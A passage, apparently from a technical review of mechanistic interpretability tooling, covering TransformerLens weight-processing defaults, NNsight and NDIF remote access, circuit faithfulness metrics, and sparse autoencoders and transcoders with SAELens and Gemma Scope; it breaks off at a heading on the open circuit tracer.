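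Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues blame engineering and infrastructure for some of the gap. Their timings suggest that by late 2024 missing library support was not the main obstacle, at least for mid-sized models. TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene could all patch Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, and each run on a batch of 32 prompts took 0.33 seconds, so patching every head once would take under six minutes. Those timings are from an H100, though, and a student working in a free online notebook doesn't have one, so the cost of hardware is a bigger barrier for her than the software.

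The other explanation is that researchers use small models because small models are good enough, and Nanda's advice to beginners rests on this view. Some of GPT-2 Small's circuits are also already known, so researchers can check new code against them. To show that their 2026 framework worked, Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the heads of GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task, and the three published name mover heads had the three strongest negative effects. They could have used newer models through nnterp, so missing support can't be why they chose GPT-2 Small. Their other two demonstrations used LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma 2 2B.

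Other fields have the same gap. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues linked 1,629 foundation models (large pretrained models that others can adapt) to about half a million papers, from all fields of science, that cite them. In 2015, the average model scientists used was 5.4 times as large as the average model developers built. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model in use, and nearly three-quarters of the models in use had fewer than a billion parameters. Most of these scientists were not doing interpretability and had no reason to use TransformerLens. Trišović and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty cause the gap, and both would affect interpretability researchers too. But vision models made up nearly half of the use in 2024, so the study's figure isn't directly comparable with the one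 for interpretability.

More recent evidence is more limited. *Modelpedia* (2026) is a catalogue of 1,026 findings about models that a language model extracted from 2024 and 2025 papers at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Among language models, Llama, GPT and Mistral appear most often. But the catalogue covers all kinds of research on models, and its GPT family includes closed models whose internals outsiders can't examine, so it doesn't show whether the 60.6% has gone up or down. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still describes much interpretability research as relying on simplified tasks and small models. This fits the older survey, though it is a judgement and not a count.

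Whether the gap matters depends on how well results transfer from small models to large ones. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* treats small models as useful for controlled tests but warns that the results may not carry over to realistic settings. Méloux and colleagues found less consistent circuits in Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, which is one reason to worry. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises a related concern about architectures, estimating that the vast majority of work has covered three families of model: convolutional networks for images, BERT-like text models and GPT-like text models. When almost everyone studies transformers, a researcher can't easily tell which findings are true of neural networks in general and which only of transformers.

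### Remote access to large models

A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, or at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each. Most university groups can't set up that much hardware for one experiment, whatever library they use. NDIF, the shared server for NNsight experiments, lets them study such models without setting up the hardware themselves.

When a researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, the library first records her operations as a graph, for example "take the output of layer 5, replace the value at position 6, save the final scores". If she sets `remote=True`, NNsight sends this graph to NDIF as a small text file. NDIF inserts the operations into a run of the model and returns only the values she asked to save. She can develop the experiment with a small model on her own computer and then run nearly the same code on a large one.

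The graph format also lets researchers share a model safely. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let users run any code, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only the recorded operations and applies them without permanently changing the model, so many people can use one copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same experiments on NDIF and on a researcher's own cluster, using models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more, mainly because it had already loaded them.

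NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, alongside much smaller models and an image generator. NDIF can also load other models on request. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, using the machines is free but requires a US affiliation or a US collaborator, though anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. Closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude are unavailable unless their developers adopt the system. Within those limits, NDIF removes much of the engineering barrier that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described. If that barrier was the main problem, repeating their survey on papers from 2025 and 2026 should show US-based researchers studying larger models. If those researchers still mostly use small models, cost and engineering were probably not the main reasons for choosing them.

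### Vision models and other networks

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prisma* that missing tools held back mechanistic interpretability of vision models. Language researchers had TransformerLens, SAELens and downloadable SAEs, while vision researchers had to build most of this themselves. Prisma gives them hook points for more than 75 image and video transformers, more than 80 trained SAEs, and tutorials. It keeps TransformerLens's names and hook system so that researchers can move easily between language and vision.

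*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists convolutional image networks as one of the three families that dominated past research, so people were already studying image models without Prisma. Vision researchers lacked tools for applying the methods popular in language research to newer, transformer-based image models. NNsight could already give access to the internals of these models, since it works with any PyTorch network. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this but say it isn't designed for vision. They were presenting a new library, so they had some reason to emphasise the lack of one, and they call tools only part of the explanation.

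Methods from language research don't always suit images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, which have no fixed vocabulary, and many vision models don't predict a next token. A researcher can't compute the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" if the model doesn't produce scores for words, so she needs another metric. SAEs also behaved differently on images. In GPT-2 Small, between 12 and 74 features are active on each token, while in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Joseph and colleagues found about 500 active features on each image patch. They suggest several possible reasons, including that images may contain more information and that they trained the SAEs with methods from language research, which may not work as well on images. If the training methods are part of the cause, Prisma's users may be studying messier features than they need to.

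Other kinds of network fit existing libraries even less well. Poupart built TDHook because models for image captioning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, often have several inputs and outputs or consist of separate networks. He chose the features in his comparison with other libraries to show TDHook's strengths, but the difficulty he describes is real. A reinforcement learning agent may have one network that picks actions and another that estimates how much reward to expect. TransformerLens was built for a single network that takes in text and scores the next token, so a researcher studying how the agent's two networks influence each other would first have to write her own tools.

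## How default settings change results

Until version 3, TransformerLens processed the weights of every model it loaded, unless the user turned this off. It folded layer normalisation into neighbouring weights, centred the weights that write to the residual stream, and centred the matrix that produces the output scores.

### Folding layer normalisation

Before each layer in GPT-2 reads the residual stream, the model applies layer normalisation. This step subtracts the vector's average from each number, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale w and adds a learned offset b. The layer then multiplies the result by its own weight matrix W and adds its own offset B.

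If z is the vector after the subtraction and the division, the remaining steps are

(z × w + b)W + B = zW′ + B′

where W′ is W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of w, and B′ = bW + B. If the scale doubles a number and the matrix then triples it, a single matrix can multiply it by six. The library works out W′ and B′ once, on loading, and drops w and b. The layer's output stays the same, because the library has only combined two multiplications into one.

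Folding the learned scale into a neuron's input weights helps a researcher who wants to know what makes the neuron fire. The easy way to find out is to multiply the residual stream by the input weights, but without folding, this gives the wrong answer if she forgets the scale. In *Further Comments*, a set of notes on the library's options, the developers call this an easy mistake and argue that it never makes sense to think of the scale and the matrix as separate. Folding doesn't remove the division by the standard deviation, which they call "by far the most irritating part" of layer normalisation.

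### Centring what components write

Layer normalisation starts by subtracting the average, so GPT-2 never uses the average of a residual stream vector. For example, layer normalisation (without the learned scale and offset) turns both (3, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0) into (1.22, −1.22, 0). The library can therefore subtract the average from everything components write to the stream without affecting any later layer. In GPT-2 Small, this removes one of the stream's 768 dimensions.

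This step was on by default, although the developers doubted that it was useful. *Further Comments* includes the line "Why is removing this dimension useful? I have no idea!"

Removing a vector's average changes what the next layer receives in models that use RMSNorm, including Llama and many other recent models. RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of its average squared value, without subtracting the average first. It turns (3, 1, 2) into (1.39, 0.46, 0.93), but it turns the same vector with its average removed, (1, −1, 0), into (1.22, −1.22, 0). Folding the scale into the next layer's weights still works, and *FlashNorm* (2024) does this to make models run faster. On the reference page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, TransformerLens' developers tell users to turn off offset folding and the centring that goes with it when a model uses RMSNorm.

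### Centring the output scores

The library also adjusts the matrix that produces the logits, so that the logits for each prediction average zero. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of token i = e^(logit i) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j)

Subtracting the same number c from every logit divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^c, so the probabilities don't change. For example, three tokens with logits (2, 1, 0) have centred logits (1, 0, −1), and both sets give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This holds for RMSNorm models too, because it depends only on the softmax.

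The logit difference between the first two tokens is also 1 in both versions, but the first token's own logit falls from 2 to 1. This matters when a researcher measures how much one component contributed to a token's score. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. In the original model, the researcher could easily report that the head strongly supports "John", although it has no effect on the probabilities. Centring reduces the head's contribution to 0, so this default prevents a mistake that users might not notice.

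### A fourth step

The TransformerLens migration guide lists these three steps as the old default, but its command for restoring the old behaviour also applies a fourth, which moves value biases out of the attention heads and into a single offset for the whole layer. A value bias is a constant that a head adds to the information it passes on. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the bias adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the prompt, and moving the biases leaves the layer's total output unchanged.

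Processing moves a constant from each head's output to the layer, so ablating a head can give different results in the original and processed models. Setting a head's output to zero removes the constant in the original model but not in the processed one, so an ablation like the one in Nanda's demo could give a different result with unprocessed weights. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts gives the same result in both models, because the original model's average includes the constant.

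### Which results depend on the processing

Many experiments give the same results with either setting. Nanda's sweep over layers and positions would produce the same grid of scores, apart from rounding, because it copies whole residual stream vectors between runs and measures a logit difference. Attention patterns and MLP neuron activations also stay the same.

Centring is a much bigger risk for SAEs and probes, because researchers train them on one set of activations and may then use them on another. A typical SAE treats a feature as active when a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation is above a threshold. Suppose a feature has weights (1, 1, 0) and a threshold of 2. On the original activation (3, 1, 2), the sum is 4 and the feature is active. Centring subtracts the activation's average, 2, to give (1, −1, 0), so the sum is 0 and the feature is off. A feature with weights (1, −1,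 0) would have a sum of 2 in both cases. Centring changes the sum by the activation's average multiplied by the total of the feature's weights, so some features are badly wrong and others are unaffected. The software gives no error, because the two activations have the same shape.

A probe has the same problem, and a probe trained on unprocessed activations can also learn to use the average, which GPT-2 itself does not use, so its success can be misleading. Centring prevents this.

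SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that TransformerLens' default processing "may break your SAE", since researchers train most SAEs on raw activations. It recommends a TransformerLens command that loads the model without processing. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* adds that it's often best to turn off the centring of writing weights when training. So the two libraries, which researchers often use together, needed opposite settings. Someone who learned to load a model from a TransformerLens tutorial and then downloaded an SAE would get the wrong combination unless she had read the warning. The developers don't report how much damage this does. For the residual stream, it should mostly affect models with layer normalisation, such as GPT-2, because TransformerLens can't centre the stream of an RMSNorm model without changing its outputs.

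### What changed in version 3.0

The bridge in TransformerLens 3.0 keeps a model's published weights to avoid the mismatches that came with reimplementation. Larson writes that users who want the processing now have to ask for it by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

The change in TransformerLens's default settings makes old and new results harder to compare. The old names for hook points still work, so a researcher can replace the loading command in a 2024 notebook and run the rest without an error. But `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` in GPT-2 now gives her an uncentred vector. Its length, its similarity to other vectors and the SAE features it activates may all differ from the published results, even though the model makes the same predictions. If an older paper says only that its experiments used TransformerLens, she can't tell whether its activations were processed. She can turn on compatibility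 mode and see if the numbers match, or compare only quantities that the processing doesn't change, such as logit differences after patching.

Version 3.0 changed the default but not which experiments were possible, since users could always turn the processing off in the old loader and can turn it on in the bridge. Most users probably keep the default, because a beginner has little reason to know there is a choice. The people who set it therefore chose a method for most of the library's users, including many who would report the resulting activations as GPT-2's without mentioning the setting.

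In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the library's source code, the developers note that the library also puts a start token before every prompt by default, even for models trained without one. They do this because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when they have nothing useful to attend to. The extra token shifts every word by one position. A researcher who counts positions in a fragment of a prompt, and forgets that the fragment has its own start token, will patch the wrong word. The developers say this is the usual cause of off-by-one errors.

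### Differences nobody chose

The argument that processing leaves the outputs unchanged assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Multiplying by one merged matrix can therefore give a slightly different result from multiplying by the two original matrices in turn. The difference is usually negligible, but it can grow in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to the few that score highest. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can send the token to a different expert, which may produce quite a different output.

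The developers tested this on Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, and report the result in TransformerLens' *Special Cases*. In half precision (16 bits per number), the absolute error in the logits, compared with the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size in one logit changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by only about 0.2%, far too little to affect a finding like the one about John and Mary. But the standard deviation can be small even if a few errors are large, as they would be if the model occasionally chose a different expert, and the developers don't say how often that happened. They suggest skipping the weight processing or using higher precision.

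Reimplementing a model can also lose one of its settings. Layer normalisation adds a tiny constant, usually called epsilon, before dividing, to avoid division by zero. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* found that TransformerLens replaces a model's own epsilon with the library's. This hardly matters in ordinary GPT-2, but it did in the post's fine-tuned model, and the commenter had to change the value by hand after loading.

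Running the original code avoids these problems but exposes researchers to other people's changes to it. The change to Hugging Face's Transformers package in version 4.54, described in the opening section, shows how this can cause errors that go unnoticed. Suppose a researcher runs 32 prompts through Llama and wants to set the activation at position 5 to zero in all of them. Her code takes the first item of what the layer returns and then selects position 5. This worked before the change, but the same code would now take the first prompt and set entry 5 of its vector to zero at every position, leaving the other 31 prompts unchanged. The ablation would have almost no effect, and she would probably conclude that position 5 didn't matter.

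Dumas doesn't count the affected experiments or name any papers. His library, nnterp, automatically checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping layers has the expected effect. He describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtler errors. The old TransformerLens ran its own code, so it didn't depend on what Hugging Face's layers returned, and in this respect reimplementation was safer. The new bridge does depend on what those layers return, though Larson reports that new tests compare each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. Comparing outputs is a good test of the model, but it wouldn't necessarily detect a hook point that gives the user the wrong activation.

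In SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the plain PyTorch example checks whether a layer returns a bundle or an array. The NNsight examples on the same page take the first item without checking. They use Gemma 2, which Dumas doesn't list among the affected models, but someone who adapted them for Llama could run into the bug.

### How test settings change a circuit's score

The way an ablation is run can reverse a study's conclusion. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how researchers test whether a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. For the John and Mary task, faithfulness is the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, so a perfect circuit scores 100%.

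This test involves six choices. The researcher has to decide:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, its connection to one later component, or a complete path from input to output
- whether to replace activations with zeros, noise, an average, or values from another prompt
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
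- whether to damage a run on the clean prompt or repair a run on a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers that used patching and found that no two matched on all six choices. This is some evidence that shared software had not already imposed one way of testing circuits. Two of the papers, from 2020 and 2022, are weak evidence about the effect of a library released in 2022, but the later ones also differed from one another.

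Miller and colleagues retested the best-known circuit, the one for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. The researchers who discovered it had reported a faithfulness of 87%. They had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components, replacing each output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. This worried them because this version of the test most closely matches the original claim. Scores fell when they ablated every position or replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of an average, although the latter effect was not statistically significant for connections. Across all versions of the test, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

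Smaller details also affected the score. It was higher when the correct name came second in the sentence than when it came first, and it rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. The original researchers had used about seven prompts for each sentence template.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 2. Averaging across prompts first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original researchers averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

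Averages also hid wide variation between prompts. On some, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference, presumably because the full model had almost no preference between the names, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. These outliers make the average of the percentages unreliable, but scores also varied widely within the middle half of prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good explanation should work on most individual prompts, and that this circuit's good average may come partly from very high and very low scores cancelling out.

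Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a small model with four attention layers, and its score depended heavily on whether they replaced ablated activations with averages or with values from another prompt. The other recalls which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B. As a baseline for that circuit, they ablated the entire model. With averages, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. With values from a prompt about another athlete, it was right 0% of the time, because the other athlete always played a different sport and the patched values carried that answer. Miller and colleagues point out that the researchers who found this circuit weren't trying to find all of it, so a low score doesn't refute them.

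These tests can disagree about whether a connection belongs to a circuit, even when the model's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that other researchers had built from a written program. One of them reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros destroys the position information, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so by that test it doesn't belong.

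An earlier paper had used this model to test three automated methods for finding circuits, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. The methods used values from other prompts, while the answer key was based on zeros. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and tested all three against a key based on values from other prompts. All three then scored perfectly.

One of the three methods came with code that, according to Miller and colleagues, was the most popular software for patching large numbers of activations. Anyone who ran that code with its authors' settings replaced connections at every position with values from another prompt, whether or not that suited the question. Miller and colleagues released their own library, AutoCircuit, which works with TransformerLens models and lets researchers more easily compare the effects of replacing connections with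 zeros, averages or values from other prompts. The setting they suggest depends on the purpose. In the John and Mary task, they suggest zeros for including the part of the model that works out that the next word should be a name, and averages for studying only how the model picks the right name.

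## How shared training code and ready-made dictionaries spread sparse autoencoders

Activation patching requires a model and two prompts, but a sparse autoencoder is a second network that someone has to train before researchers can use it. SAELens made this training much easier from April 2024, and large published collections of trained autoencoders soon let many researchers skip it.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

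Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a paper on Google DeepMind's first large collection of SAEs, write an SAE as two functions. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f with one number per feature, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. In the original design it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is b_dec plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is.

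In Bloom's SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the input x has 768 numbers and the feature vector f has 24,576, or 32 features for every input dimension. The encoder and decoder matrices have about 18.9 million weights each. A set of SAEs for all 12 layers therefore has about 450 million parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2 Small.

The training process adjusts these weights to minimise a loss:

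loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the sum is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, an SAE has so many features that it could copy its input activations almost perfectly by using thousands of them at once, none of which would have to be interpretable. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty also makes features look less active than they are, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose an activation is 4 units of one feature's direction and λ is 2. If the SAE gives the feature an activation of a, the loss is (4 − a)² + 2a, which is lowest when a is 3. The SAE therefore learns to give 3 instead of 4, even though this doesn't reduce the number of active features.

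Newer designs avoid this by handling which features are active separately from how active they are. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. With a threshold of 2, an entry of 2.5 stays 2.5 and an entry of 1.5 becomes 0. An ordinary ReLU could also zero the 1.5 by subtracting 2 first, but that would shrink the 2.5 to 0.5.

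The loss for a JumpReLU SAE counts active features instead of adding up their sizes:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the example, the penalty is 2 for any activation above zero, so the best value of a is 4. But a count changes in jumps, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow and must use an approximate one. In their training guide, the SAELens developers say JumpReLU may be trickier to train than BatchTopK and suggest training Google DeepMind's version on at least 2 billion tokens.

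### Training an SAE with SAELens

Bloom published the first packaged version of SAELens on 6 April 2024, according to piwheels' release list, *sae-lens*. On the SAELens project page, he wrote that the library would be valuable mainly for letting people with relatively little expertise train SAEs. He also listed "Make Research like Play" as an aim, much as Nanda did for TransformerLens.

The training guide's example uses a one-layer model trained on simple stories. The user chooses the model, a dataset, the number of features (here 16,384) and a hook point, `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, where the MLP's output has 1,024 numbers. SAELens streams the stories from Hugging Face, runs the model on 256 tokens at a time and collects the activations at the hook point in a buffer. It shuffles them, because neighbouring tokens have related activations, and trains the SAE on 4,096 at a time. After 30,000 steps,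 the SAE has trained on about 123 million activations.

During the run, the library sends measurements to Weights & Biases, a website that plots training runs. There the user can watch the reconstruction error, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains, the number of active features and the number of dead features, which never activate. At the end she saves the SAE and can upload it to Hugging Face with a file of its settings. The developers estimate that a decent SAE for a real language model usually takes hours to train on one A100 GPU.

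Researchers can train an SAE without naming a behaviour, writing a prompt or defining a right answer, so when they don't yet have a question, it is much easier to start than a patching study. But each run trains on one hook point, so it normally produces a dictionary for one place in the model, and studying several places together takes extra work.

The developers advise new users to start by copying the settings of an existing SAE, which spreads outdated settings as well as good ones. In the first release, Bloom recommended always turning on ghost gradients, a trick for reviving dead features. The SAELens migration guide for version 6, released in July 2025, lists ghost gradients among the options the developers removed. They had found that having so many options confused and daunted new users. The main example in the training guide still trains an SAE with the original ReLU design, which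 the guide labels a legacy architecture.

Researchers also inherit the length of the training passages. Bloom's example configuration used 128-token passages because they took less compute, though he thought longer ones should in theory be better. Other researchers found that his GPT-2 SAEs reconstructed activations much worse after the first 128 tokens of a text. Someone who loaded them to study long documents could easily have mistaken this drop in quality for a property of GPT-2.

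### Hook-point names and the move out of TransformerLens

Early versions of SAELens depended heavily on TransformerLens. Loading an SAE also loaded the model it was trained on, which was always a TransformerLens model, and Bloom told users to pick a model from TransformerLens's table. So someone had to rewrite a new model for TransformerLens before anyone could study it with SAELens.

The names of places in the model carried over too. The file names of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs included the model's name, the hook point and the number of features. Later in 2024, Bloom and Chanin replaced the file name with two labels, one for the collection and one for the SAE. Their example loaded the SAE `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, named for the residual stream entering layer 8, from the collection `gpt2-small-res-jb`, where "res" means residual stream and "jb" refers to Bloom. In a comment beside the SAE's label,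 they warned that it wouldn't always be a hook point.

TransformerLens briefly contained SAE code, a class called HookedSAETransformer that contributors added in Meyer's first month as maintainer. The class inserts SAEs into a running model so that researchers can work with their features in the same run. Meyer removed it for version 2.0, and users have since had to get it from SAELens. TransformerLens then provided access to models and SAELens provided the SAE code, but users who installed SAELens still got both. In May 2026, DepScope's package index entry *sae-lens* listed TransformerLens as a dependency of SAELens.

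Since version 6, the developers have loosened this connection by separating SAE training from the language model code. The old names are still used, although they are no longer needed. On the Hugging Face page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs, the loading instructions for Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 model, give `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` as the example label and Bloom's GPT-2 collection as the example release. The text looks like an unadapted template, but it would be the first example that many users of those SAEs see.

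### Loading a published dictionary

SAELens's developers expect most users to load SAEs instead of training them. The user names a collection and an SAE in it, and the library downloads that SAE. The `encode` command then turns activations into feature activations. The whole experiment, including loading the model, takes about ten lines of code.

She can then look up the most active features on Neuronpedia, which the same organisation runs. The site shows the texts that activate a feature and usually a short explanation written by a language model. On pages such as *gemma-3-27b*, a visitor can jump to a feature by number, search the explanations, open a random feature, or amplify one and see how the model's text changes, all without writing code.

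Downloads suggest that use of SAELens grew quickly. About two months after the first release, Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* entry listed 2,577 downloads in a month. By May 2026, DepScope listed 18,241 a week. These figures don't show how many people used the library, because automated tests also download packages. They also don't show whether people trained SAEs or loaded existing ones.

### Which models came with dictionaries

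Training one SAE takes a few hours, but training a set for a whole model takes far more compute. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE. They saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations and used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute. They released the SAEs because these compute demands kept most researchers outside industry from doing ambitious work with SAEs.

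Google DeepMind published a successor for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs for every layer of five sizes of model, with versions for both the base models and the chat models. These are the residual stream SAEs in the three collections, where K means thousand and M means million:

| Collection | Model | Features per SAE at every layer | Wider choice |
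|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | none |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16K and 65K | layer 12, seven sizes up to 1M |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 16K and 131K | layer 20, seven sizes up to 1M |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 only |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K and 262K | four layers per model, up to 1M |

A researcher who uses a published dictionary can study only the model, the places in the model and the dictionary sizes that its makers chose. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, which covers only Gemma 3. Gemma Scope has seven dictionary sizes for studying how features change as a dictionary grows, but only at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. A researcher who found something odd when comparing sizes at layer 12 couldn't easily check whether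 it was also true of layer 5.

The recommended choices narrow this further. For each location in the model and dictionary size, Gemma Scope offers several SAEs that differ in how many features are active at once. SAELens added the collection on 5 August 2024, and the changelog in Safety's *Sae-lens* shows that the developers also added a set labelled "canonical", which spares users that choice. The example on the SAELens home page now uses the canonical SAE with 16K features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 7 features per dimension, compared with 32 in the GPT-2 example it replaced.

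Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262K features, of which 30 to 60 are active at once, for most people looking for features linked to a behaviour. McDougall and colleagues list SAEs with that many active features at only four layers of each model. People who follow the recommendation, which is sensible, will therefore all study the same four layers of a given model.

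Gemma Scope also let researchers study more parts of a model. Lieberum and colleagues point out that earlier work with SAEs on modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, often in models that outsiders couldn't use. After 2024, anyone could study every layer of two fairly capable models. Published dictionaries probably led researchers to study fewer models but more parts of each. Counting later papers by model and layer would test this better than these examples do.

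### Questions that became cheap, and two that did not

With a published dictionary, a researcher can see which features are active on a text by running the model once and sorting the encoder's output. She can also test what changes when a feature is more active by replacing the activation x with x + c × d, where d is the feature's direction and c is some number, and letting the model continue writing. A hook function can make this edit, and the dictionary supplies the direction.

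Finding out what a dictionary misses is much harder. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, x − x̂, is a vector with no features to look up. Lieberum and colleagues write that SAEs completely miss some features that larger SAEs capture, and they list measuring how much this matters as an open problem. They also ask whether some features aren't directions at all, in which case a larger SAE of the same kind might not help.

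If a search for "deception" on Neuronpedia finds nothing, the model may have no such feature, the dictionary may be too small to include it, or the feature may be listed under a poor explanation. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a way of writing explanations partly because it was better at recognising features that make the model produce a particular next token. Before that, a search would have been more likely to miss such features. The site can't help a visitor choose between these possibilities, because it can only list features that an SAE has found.

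The training text also affects what a dictionary contains. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted their SAEs' reconstructions into the model, its predictions worsened most on Europarl, a collection of multilingual European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because they trained the SAEs mostly on English. They also ran SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B on the chat version. These worsened the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself did, but the reconstruction of its activations was less convincing. They speculate that chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, someone who uses a base model's dictionary to study the chat version could miss the features that make the chat version different.

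The other difficult question is how a model computes one feature from others. The dictionaries for layers 5 and 8 are separate lists of features, and neither describes the steps between the layers. A researcher can amplify a feature at layer 5 and see which features change at layer 8, but she learns the effect only on the prompt she tested.

The MLPs make it hard to read the general rule from the weights. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an SAE feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so a feature's effect depends on everything else that reaches those neurons at the same time. A circuit that includes all of them is too large to understand, and one that treats the MLP as linear around one prompt may be wrong for another.

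### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this by training a different kind of dictionary, the transcoder. An SAE takes an activation and reproduces the same activation. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again using only a few features at a time. With the original sparsity penalty, its loss is

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. A researcher can then put the transcoder in place of the MLP and follow features through it instead of neurons.

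Suppose feature i belongs to an early layer's transcoder and feature j to a later one. Feature i adds its decoder direction d_i to the residual stream, and feature j reads the stream with its encoder weights e_j. Leaving aside attention and layer normalisation, the direct contribution of i to j is

contribution = (activation of i) × (d_i · e_j)

The dot product d_i · e_j depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.3 and feature i has an activation of 5, feature i adds 1.5 to feature j's input. When feature i is off, it adds nothing. The researcher can therefore separate what is true of the model in general from what happened on one prompt, which an SAE on its own doesn't allow.

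Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and found that they were at least as sparse, faithful and human-interpretable as SAEs. They then used transcoders to study how GPT-2 Small chooses a year later than a given one, which earlier researchers had studied with other methods. A transcoder learns only to match the MLP's output, so it could compute that output differently from the MLP. A circuit made of its features is therefore good evidence about the model only if interventions on the model itself confirm it.

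Transcoders needed little new software. Bloom wrote on the first SAELens page that people were already training them and that a few changes to the library would support them. The main difference from training SAEs is that the code needs activations from two places instead of one. Published collections of transcoders also grew, as SAE collections had. Gemma Scope had one set of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B, while Gemma Scope 2 has them for every layer of every model it covers.

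### The open circuit tracer

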